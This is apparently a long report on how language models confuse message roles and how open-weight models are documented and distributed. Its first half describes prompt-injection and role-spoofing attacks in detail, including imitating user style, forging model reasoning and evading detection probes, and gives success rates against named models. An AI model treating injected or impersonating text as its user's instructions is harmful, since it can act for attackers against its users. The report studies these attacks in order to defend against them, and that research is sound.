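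Before this training, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After it, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. So the training had made the model less sensitive to roles, although the model would have scored extremely well on a test with attacks only in user messages.

The team next trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system message asks the model to classify a question as seeking a fact, an opinion or a hypothesis, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The right response is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't pass the tests by memorising attacks. The table shows how often the model resisted attacks from public collections.

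| Attacks | Original model | After training | After adding swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |

The first round of training helped, but partly for the wrong reason. The model had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers hardly changed. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, which produced the better scores in the last column.

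The researchers then found that the model also used position to determine rank, giving special weight to whatever came first in the prompt. When they put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the operator's main instruction, success on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Adding blank tokens had a similar effect. So did changing only the position numbers the model uses to track word order, which confirmed that distance from the start was responsible.

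Many real system messages begin with general sentences of this kind, so an operator could weaken the main instruction by writing a longer introduction. Wang and colleagues also reduced this effect with more training examples, but they expect fixing one shortcut will usually leave others. They studied only two roles, and their main model is now old.

### Judging the speaker by style

Ye and colleagues studied which role newer models internally assign to a piece of text. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text under five role labels and trained a probe to identify the label from the model's internal state. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the labels.

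The researchers first applied the probe to GPT-OSS 20B, using a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probe identified the model's reasoning as its own reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% when they removed the labels and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside a user message. The model apparently recognised reasoning by its style, whatever the label.

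The same thing happened with user messages in four open-weight models. Text written by real users still registered as user text with 76–88% probability when it was labeled as coming from a tool. The probability that it was a tool result never exceeded 20%.

To see whether this mattered in practice, the team ran 1,000 attacks on an agent that was summarising web pages. The harmful request was always the same, but the surrounding text gave different accounts of where it came from. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest user scores, meaning the request registered least as user text, and 70% in the group with the highest. Only 24% of the wordings attributed the request to the user, yet these accounted for all of the top 5% by user score, so an email that merely claims to be from the user is more dangerous than it looks.

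Outsiders can also imitate a model's reasoning, which the model normally trusts and acts on. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models and succeeded about 60% of the time on a set of harmful requests. When they rewrote the imitation in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is fairly strong evidence that style is a cause of the failure.

They conclude that the boundaries between roles don't exist inside the model. That is probably too strong, because Zhan and colleagues changed an attack's success rate by up to 66 percentage points without altering any of its visible characters. Models respond to the real markers, but often not enough to outweigh other signs of who is speaking.

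### Tests of impersonation on newer models

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) defines role spoofing as text in a tool result impersonating the user. Its attack combined both kinds of sign by imitating a user's writing style and the structure around a message, with only ordinary tokens and no reserved ones.

A model may refuse a harmful task even when the real user asks for it. To distinguish these refusals from cases where the model recognised that the request did not come from the user, the researchers gave each task twice, once as a direct request from the user (the control) and once in a tool result. The success rate for requests in tool results, divided by the rate for direct requests, shows how close the impersonator came to having the user's authority. The table lists these ratios for office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, from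 highest to lowest.

| Model | User asks | Tool result asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 did the fewest tasks for the real user, so its ratio is high even though fewer than a third of the attacks succeeded. That ratio, 103.6%, is within the margin of error of 100%, so it doesn't mean that the model prefers impostors.

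The team also built a simpler test in which the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool of harmless everyday jobs, such as adding a meeting to a calendar or forwarding an email from a certain sender. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Without an attack, all the models made the correct tool call in over 95% of cases. This test measures more clearly whether a model can distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's, while the AgentDojo results better indicate how much harm could follow.

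These tests assume a fairly powerful attacker who can put any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in a format that escapes some characters, which makes an imitation less exact. With that format, GPT-5.4's ratio was still 86.6%, but the attack didn't work on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers used JSON, another common format, and escaped quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The permissive assumption explains only a small part of the result for GPT-5.4, but the choice of format made a large difference for Opus 5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so current ratios could be lower.

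The results also qualify Zhan and colleagues' finding that, on older open-weight models, ordinary tokens usually made a much weaker imitation than reserved ones. Keeping reserved tokens out of tool results is still worthwhile, but Edelman and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed without them.

### How training can move the weakness

Recognising a speaker correctly isn't a hard calculation. Edelman and colleagues designed a very small two-layer network that can follow any of three rules, depending on its settings.

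| Rule for identifying the speaker | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Trust real and imitation markers | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Trust only real markers | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The two rules that use markers differ only in η, a number that sets how much an imitation marker counts. At η = 0 the network ignores imitations, and at η = 1 it treats them like real markers. In a conversation with no imitation markers, every value of η gives the same output, so training on such conversations does not move η toward the correct value.

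The team then trained a small network on artificial conversations to see which rule it would learn. The first stage used mostly unlabeled text, like much of what real models learn from, and the second used properly labeled conversations. After the second stage, the network identified speakers almost perfectly in normal conversations, but it relied on the content of what they said, so misleading content led it to misidentify them.

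In a third stage, the researchers trained the network to resist misleading content. It learned to rely on markers instead, but it didn't distinguish real markers from imitations. Attacks using only imitation markers, which had failed before, now succeeded. Attacks that combined imitation markers with misleading content worked throughout.

A two-layer network is much simpler than a commercial model, but a test on Qwen3.5-27B gave a compatible result. Training Qwen against misleading content raised its accuracy against a few kinds of imitation marker to at most 36.2%, and didn't help against imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training it against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training a model on one known kind of attack may therefore greatly improve its resistance to that attack but help little against others.

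Commercial models seem to rely on both markers and content, to differing degrees. When researchers asked models whether a short passage in a conversation had come from a tool, misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Testing with only imitation markers or only misleading content could make either model look much safer than it is.

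### Detecting a mistaken role

The runtime can always identify the true role of a message, because it applied the label. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect impersonation. If text came from a tool but the model treats it as the user's, the runtime can stop before the model acts.

One way to check whom a model treats as the sender of a text is to ask it. This worked well at first, but it takes extra computation, and an attacker can include instructions on how to answer. With such instructions, asking exposed almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and only a quarter of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

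A probe avoids both problems. The researchers trained one to detect, from the model's internal state at each token, whether the text was a tool result. The training conversations had real markers but random tokens for content, so the probe could not learn any role's style. It separated clean conversations from attacks almost perfectly, including attacks that direct questioning had missed. It also outperformed probes trained on real injection examples when the researchers allowed at most 1% false alarms.

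This approach suits open-weight models because an operator can read their internal state, whereas closed models depend on the company that runs them to apply it. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes using probes to flag injected instructions.

The probe detects only impersonation. It does not detect cases where the model follows an ordinary instruction in a web page while correctly identifying the page as its source. An attacker who has the model's weights could also train a similar probe and search for text that evades it.

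### Comparing the remedies

Training is the easiest remedy to distribute, because the improvement is in the weights and works in every runtime that applies the right template. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to teach models finer distinctions, using five levels of authority and penalising a violation more severely when it overrides a higher level. But more levels won't help if the model misidentifies the speaker, and the experiments by Wang and Edelman suggest that models often still rely on some shortcut after training.

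Developers can also make roles easier to recognise by changing how the model represents its input. Wang and colleagues leave a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the system message occupies positions 0 to 8, the next token gets position 9 plus a fixed number instead of 9. The words stay in order within each message, and the gap clearly marks for the model where one message ends. They report that the model separates roles substantially better.

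Other researchers add a role signal to every token or process each role in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues point out that these studies, including Wang's, report better resistance to prompt injection but don't test that resistance against imitation markers. The omission matters because imitation markers got past the networks trained only on misleading content. These designs would also require runtimes to track each token's role and pass it to the model.

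The remaining option is to limit what can happen when the model is wrong. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list measures such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, isolating it, and requiring a person's approval. An assistant summarising email doesn't need permission to send it. If the operator removes that permission for the task, the stranger's email can't cause the assistant to send the invoices, even if the model mistakes it for a message from the user, though it could still make the summary misleading.

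Permissions are the most dependable protection against serious harm because they don't require the model to identify the speaker. They are also the most restrictive, since many people want an assistant that reads email and then acts on it. Human approval is a reasonable compromise if the person sees exactly what the assistant is about to do. If another model gives the approval instead, the protection again depends on a model identifying the speaker. He et al. describe an automatic reviewer that recognised an action as dangerous but allowed it because the software had labelled an attacker's text as the user's.

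## Model cards and what they leave out

A model card is the documentation page in a model's repository. Most popular models have one, but publishers can write almost anything in it. Few cards cover how often the model refuses harmful requests or how easily it mistakes a third party's text for the user's, which an operator would want to know when deciding how much access to give the model.

### The original proposal

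In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. People often date the paper to 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January.

Mitchell and colleagues were responding to failures found only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had higher error rates for darker-skinned women. A single accuracy score can hide this difference. If a system is right for 99% of the people in one group and 60% in another, and the first group makes up nine tenths of the test photos, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each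 group, and for combinations such as age and race.

Their card has nine sections.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the thresholds for decisions |
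| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same information, if the developer can share it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Left open |
| Caveats and recommendations | Left open |

The original model card proposal lets developers adapt the sections to the model and doesn't require them to reveal private information or their training techniques. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest in *Model Cards Revisited* that many cards contain little about ethics because the proposal left that topic vague and put it near the end.

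The proposal's two example cards describe a model that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. Each model does one narrow task, so a developer can list its typical errors. Listing them is much harder for a chat model, which people can ask about anything. The card's nine sections also don't cover whether loading the model's files runs code, or whether a third party has changed the files since the developer's release.

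### The README and its fields

Hugging Face adopted a looser version of the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a card as the repository's `README.md`, a text file with a block of metadata at the top. The text should cover the model's intended uses, limitations, training, datasets and test results. None of this is compulsory, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says publishers don't need a card at all.

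If someone trained Qwen3.5-4B further on financial text, the block might look like this:

```
---
license: apache-2.0
language:
  - en
pipeline_tag: text-generation
library_name: transformers
base_model: Qwen/Qwen3.5-4B
base_model_relation: finetune
tags:
  - finance
---
```

The dashes mark the beginning and end of the block. The website's software reads the fields between them, and everything below the block is free text for people to read.

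| Field | What the website does with it | What the website checks or fills in |
|---|---|---|
| `license` | Shows it on the page and uses it as a search filter | The editor offers common licences, but publishers can enter their own |
| `pipeline_tag` | Uses the task as a search filter and to choose a demo for the page | The editor accepts only known tasks |
| `library_name` | Identifies the software that loads the model | The website can recognise some libraries from the files |
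| `base_model` | Shows the parent model and lists this one among its descendants | The website can infer the type of relationship |
| `datasets` | Names the training data and uses it as a search filter | The website links to datasets that are on the hub |
| `tags` | Shows them and uses them as search filters | Publishers can invent any tag |

These checks concern the form of an entry, and Hugging Face describes no check that the publisher has the right to apply the licence or started from the named base model. If a repackager names Qwen3.5-4B as the base model, the repackaged model therefore appears in the list of Qwen3.5-4B's descendants even if its file contains a tampered template. The list also omits derived models whose publishers leave the base model field empty.

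### Documentation, labels and evidence

Documentation is what a publisher tells readers about a model. A label is a short value, such as a tag or a licence name, that people and programs use to sort models. Evidence is a test result described in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. One web page can show all three, along with the labels from Hugging Face's malware scans, and someone reading quickly may give them equal weight.

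A publisher can write "This model is safe for children" in the README and label the model `child-safe` without testing it. Evidence would be a report that this exact version gave harmful answers to, for example, 3 of 400 test questions. The report would include the questions, the chat template, the system message and the method of judging the answers.

Test details such as the chat template can greatly change a model's safety results. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, for example, Llama 3 8B refused harmful requests far less reliably without its chat template. A model card that reported only the results with the template would be accurate, but it would mislead an operator whose software left the template out.

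The metadata block can also hold test results, with the name of the test, the score and a source. Hugging Face's example is the model Yi-34B, which scored 64.59 on a set of science questions according to a public leaderboard. A reader can check that score against the leaderboard, but publishers don't have to name a source.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the safety sections of model cards often contain only general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content". Developers leave out how they tested the model, which failures they saw and what kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. The researchers propose a separate safety card with this information, along with details of the model's safety training and of any other models that influenced it.

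### What surveys of cards have found

The share of models with a card depends on which models are counted. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of all models on Hugging Face in 2025. Chae and colleagues found them for 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026. The difference doesn't show an improvement over time, because the second sample excludes the many abandoned and experimental models on the hub. Hugging Face also writes some cards itself, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists documenting its most-downloaded models among the company's safety measures.

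Chae and colleagues counted several other things in the same 500 models.

| What the researchers looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The researchers searched the cards for words from a US government list of AI risks. This method can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer, so the 75.2% is less reassuring than it looks. The most common topics were information security (288 models), chemical, biological and nuclear risks (256), and harmful bias (183).

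An acceptable-use policy sets out what people may not do with a model. The count of 106 excludes Qwen's policy because neither Qwen's cards nor its licences mention it. Qwen made 19.2% of the models in the sample, so including its models would nearly double the share. Leaving them out seems right, since users can hardly follow a policy they haven't been told about.

Even a visible policy may have little force. According to Chae and colleagues, 61.4% of the models use permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant rights too broad to allow bans on particular uses. US courts have also been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it.

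Among the 500, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. Popularity may still matter across the whole hub, where rarely downloaded models probably account for most of the missing cards. But a user choosing between two well-known models can't assume that the more popular one has better safety documentation.

A model card's length is a poor guide to how much it covers safety, because a developer can fill a card with benchmark scores and sample code. The developer's identity was a better guide. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety-related words, and Qwen's tended to contain fewer.

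Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face in *AI Transparency Atlas*. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65% mentioned a safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about a fifth discussed how to interpret the model's workings.

The same team found 947 different section names, though this total may include documents from five leading AI companies. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names, and even licence information had eight. People can cope with this variety, but it would make it hard for a program to compare safety information across thousands of models.

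Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with 26 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. Sixteen of the sets of guidelines call for developers to explain how they protect a model against outside threats, but none of the cards included this explanation. Only one described measures to make the model more robust or less harmful. Six assessed the risks of using the model, including four of the praised cards. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage, but the pattern matches the larger study's finding that developers document performance much more consistently than safety.

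### Licences and lineage in adapted models

The surveys of popular models mostly describe original developers' work. Laufer and colleagues also studied what happens to a model's information when other people adapt it, using 320,065 pairs of a model and a finetuned descendant. The licences differed in 14.98% of the pairs (roughly 48,000).

Most changes went from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to copyleft licences, which require people to share adapted versions on the same terms. Descendants of models under Google's Gemma licence, for example, were most often labelled Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes an adapted model to pass on its terms, which ban certain uses, but Apache and MIT contain no such bans. A company that trusts the descendant's label could unknowingly break the original terms.

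Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs publishers' fear of legal action. Habit may explain part of the pattern more simply. Apache 2.0 and MIT are among the most common licences on the hub, and publishers who choose a familiar licence without checking the parent model's terms would produce much the same drift. In both cases, the `license` field records the latest publisher's choice, which may differ from what the original developer allowed.

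Cards also get shorter as people adapt models. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its descendant's, and about 30% of descendants have cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. This wording appears in cards for finetunes and adapters, so it probably comes from the libraries that people use to train them.

A short card may be enough for a faithful quantized copy if it links to the original. A finetuned model needs new safety tests because even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Safety results copied from the parent's card may no longer be true. Yet publishers tend to write less when a model's behaviour may have changed.

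The record of ancestry is incomplete too. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees from what publishers had declared, so they couldn't include a descendant whose publisher hadn't named its parent. Chae and colleagues point out that a model can also learn from another model's answers without using its weights. Developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, although it can affect what the new model refuses.

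### Tags on models with refusals removed

Some publishers deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise it. One method, abliteration, edits the weights so that the model loses its tendency to refuse. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. New tools let people without expert knowledge use the method.

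Stokel-Walker's July figure of more than 6,500 covers models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". It may therefore include models altered in other ways, and comparing it with the May figure doesn't show how fast the number grew. A count based on tags also misses models whose publishers didn't label them.

These models have legitimate uses. Michigan Public mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable.

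There is also evidence that people misuse uncensored models, but it doesn't show how often. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) studies 212 real cases and identifies eight language models behind criminal services, some of which used uncensored models. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated code for attacks. Michigan Public cites a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. People run these models on their own computers, so neither the developer nor the hub can see what they ask.

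An accurate tag makes a model whose refusals have been removed easier to find. Someone who wants help with a scam can find one by filtering the hub, which takes no technical skill. Determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that this is different from distributing ready-made models to everyone.

The same tag lets a moderator find thousands of these models with one search, a company keep them out of its products, and a researcher count them. Without tags, a moderator would have to rely on names and descriptions or test each model with harmful requests, because the file is valid whether or not the weights have been altered.

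Honest tags seem worth having for as long as the hub allows the models. People who want these models can also find them by name or through forum recommendations, so removing the tags would probably hinder moderators more than criminals. But the benefit to moderators is so far mostly theoretical, since many tagged models remain online. It would also shrink if Hugging Face deleted models because of their tags, since publishers would then stop adding tags.

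### Hugging Face's rules and its reply

Hugging Face's content policy doesn't ban removing refusals as such. According to the May 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A general chat model without its refusals might write malicious code on request, but its publisher can plausibly say it wasn't designed for that.

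Another, stricter clause requires uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use a model to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which reproduces text from August 2026. The clause covers what a model could do, whatever its publisher intended, and deliberately removing all of a model's refusals seems hard to reconcile with it. However, ConductAtlas associates the clause with Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

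Users can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, and Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts. A "not-for-all-audiences" tag also places a message in front of the card, which visitors can click past. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that Hugging Face's policy centres on consent, including people's consent to what they see. A warning tag serves that aim well, but it doesn't protect the victim of a phishing email written with the model, because the victim never visits the page.

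Stokel-Walker found that enforcement was uneven. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive cyberattacks. In November, the same account still offered another version without that description. The publisher claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 model "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

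Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not others. If it acted because of the model's description, the decision fits the rule about what a model is designed for, and it also encourages publishers to keep the altered weights and write a vaguer card.

### Documentation required by law

Hugging Face lets publishers decide what goes in a model card, but governments have begun to require some documentation. Chae and colleagues point out that the safety disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) apply mainly to models that took a great deal of computation to train. The thresholds are 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

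A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per training token. By that estimate, a model with four billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold only after training on about 417 trillion tokens, and California's after ten times as many. Small open models are therefore far below both thresholds.

The AI Act also requires documentation for general-purpose models below the threshold. Developers must keep technical records for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a form for this documentation. But the Act exempts a model from these duties if its licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about its use. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as posing systemic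 risk, and the EU presumes that models above the threshold pose such a risk.

| Type of documentation | Open models it reaches | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's model card | Any model whose publisher writes one | Everyone |
| The EU's model documentation form | Systemic-risk models, and smaller general-purpose ones whose terms don't meet the exemption | Regulators on request, and in part companies that build on the model |
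| California's transparency report | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Everyone |
| A machine-readable bill of materials | Any model whose publisher or user writes one | Whoever receives it |

California's law requires developers of models above its threshold to publish a report with each release, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law covers open-weight models too, but few are likely to be large enough to exceed the threshold.

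Neither law does much to regulate people who adapt models. Quantizing a model or removing its refusals takes very little computation compared with training it, so someone who does either is unlikely to count as the developer of a new large model under these rules. Users of these adapted versions still depend mainly on the model card.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a faulty component, a company can search its lists for it. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX includes a place for a model card. Anyone can fill in these fields for a small or repackaged model as well as for a large original.

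Such a list can include a hash of each file, which ties the description to particular weights and a particular template. A README has no such link, and it stays the same if someone replaces the weights beside it. Fixed field names would also help with the inconsistency that Mamirov and colleagues found. They propose 20 to 30 essential fields for all high-impact models, published in JSON so that programs can compare them. Programs could then find every model whose publisher hadn't reported a safety test, but the fields alone wouldn't show whether a reported test had taken place.

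## Who decides

Hugging Face has the most influence over how people publish and run open-weight models, but it shares that influence with the maintainers of PyTorch and llama.cpp, OpenAI, the developers of popular models, and thousands of repackagers. They have different kinds of influence, and someone who can write a specification may be unable to make anyone follow it.

### Four powers

Anyone can publish a format, but only a program's maintainers can set its defaults, which affect everyone who never opens the settings.

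Refusing means turning away whatever doesn't comply. A loader can stop with an error, and a hub can decline to host a file.

The last power comes from size. People copy a large company or project so that their own work is compatible with it, whether or not it meant to set an example. OpenAI designed ChatML for models that nobody could download, but Qwen adopted it.

| Convention | Who published it | Who sets the default | Who can refuse | Whom others copy |
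|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Python's and PyTorch's developers | PyTorch, and libraries that override its loader | PyTorch, Hugging Face | PyTorch |
| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, vLLM | The loader's maintainers, Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| GGUF | llama.cpp's maintainers | llama.cpp's maintainers | Makers of runtimes, Hugging Face | llama.cpp |
| Custom code | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, operators | Hugging Face |
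| Chat templates | Hugging Face (the mechanism), model developers (the contents) | Model developers, then repackagers | Operators, Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Special tokens | Model developers | Hugging Face | Makers of runtimes | Hugging Face |
| Order of roles | OpenAI | Model developers, through training | Template authors, for roles they don't support | OpenAI |
| Model cards | Researchers at Google, then Hugging Face | Hugging Face, authors of training libraries | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

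Hugging Face is in every row except the one on roles because it runs the largest hub and develops Transformers. It relies much more on defaults than on refusal. Transformers doesn't run a repository's custom code unless the user allows it, but the hub accepts pickle files and models without a model card.

A default only holds if the libraries built on top leave it alone, and flair's developers turned off PyTorch's restricted loader.

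OpenAI has little control over who copies its formats. Its own open-weight models now use the Harmony format, but Qwen's still use ChatML, which OpenAI created. Qwen is also large, yet it changed its tokenizer to match what others were doing. A single repackager has much less influence than either company, but repackagers together choose the template in most people's copies.

### Safetensors moves to a foundation

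On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, repository and governance. The PyTorch Foundation also hosts PyTorch and vLLM.

Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and sit on the project's technical steering committee. The file format, the programming interface and the way the hub handles the files stayed the same. Outsiders now have a documented route to becoming maintainers.

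Hugging Face gave up formal control over publishing the format but kept the Transformers library and the hub, including the hub's scans and labels. It can still decide which weights files to accept and which ones its software looks for first.

Safetensors was already open source, so anyone could copy the code. The trademark still matters because anyone releasing a copy under another name would have to persuade the original's users and tool developers to switch. A future owner of Hugging Face can't take the name away or close the repository, but it could still influence the project through the two maintainers Hugging Face employs.

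The transfer may affect security most through PyTorch, whose save function produces pickle files by default. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team to let PyTorch itself save models as safetensors, but neither has promised to make safetensors the default.

### Who employs llama.cpp's maintainers

GGUF's specification comes from the project behind llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started. Hugging Face announced in February 2026 that he and his team were joining the company. The team kept control of technical decisions, and the code remained open source. Many other contributors work elsewhere.

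Hugging Face employs the lead developers of safetensors and GGUF, the two main alternatives to pickle. A foundation owns the name and repository of safetensors but not of GGUF, whose main protection against a change of owner is its wide use.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) gives the price as $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion of that is for Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion for keeping its staff, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

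The deal had not closed by 4 December 2026. The companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) compares his promises with the company's securities filing. The filing includes three of them: the platform will stay open, people can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, and other chipmakers' products will remain supported.

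The promise not to require Nvidia hardware isn't in the filing, and Inside the Suits treats it as Huang's own. He also made it on Nvidia's corporate blog, so it's more than a personal remark, but a company has to be more careful about what it tells investors in a filing. The distinction looked important when Huang resigned on 11 November, but he returned as chief executive on 1 December.

None of these promises is about security. Huang lists safety among the things Nvidia's engineers could help improve but gives no details, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the hub would keep accepting pickle files or start checking templates. The promise that people can upload what they choose would, if taken literally, count against a ban on pickle, but Nvidia presumably allows for exceptions, since Hugging Face already removes some uploads.

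### Regulators and critics

The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials are asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026). The department declined to comment. The department and French competition authorities were already investigating Nvidia's conduct.

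Some critics want regulators to block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, compared the deal to a carmaker buying both the main fuel distributor and the main training system for mechanics. Nvidia could quietly favour its own products, for example with subsidised computing or better documentation. w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* quotes a Bank of America analyst as saying that the deal would give Nvidia "control of the town square".

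Nvidia's defenders can point to its business interest in open models. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), one commentator argues that more competition among models and cloud services lowers their prices and leaves more of the money for chipmakers. Another thinks Hugging Face probably needs a richer owner to grow.

This is a good reason to expect Nvidia to keep the hub open to every developer's models, but not to expect equal treatment for other companies' chips, which compete with its own. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They will get some of the purchase money but lose their stake in a company that didn't sell chips.

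The maintainers of Safetensors, for example, could favour one chipmaker without openly breaking a promise. The project plans to load tensors directly onto accelerators, including through Nvidia's CUDA software and AMD's ROCm. If the maintainers finished the CUDA version a year before the ROCm version, AMD's chips would still be nominally supported in the meantime. One practical benefit of the transfer is that documented governance lets AMD's engineers contribute the missing work themselves.

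If the deal closes, Nvidia will own the largest hub and the library that sets many of the defaults, and it will employ the people who lead both formats. There's no evidence that it wants to weaken their security. But a change in one company's priorities could then affect most of the conventions in the table at once.

### What formal bodies have done

People who share language models use little of what formal standards bodies have produced. In 2022, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 15938-17, a standard for compressed neural networks that addresses much the same problem as quantization. But Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp load other formats.

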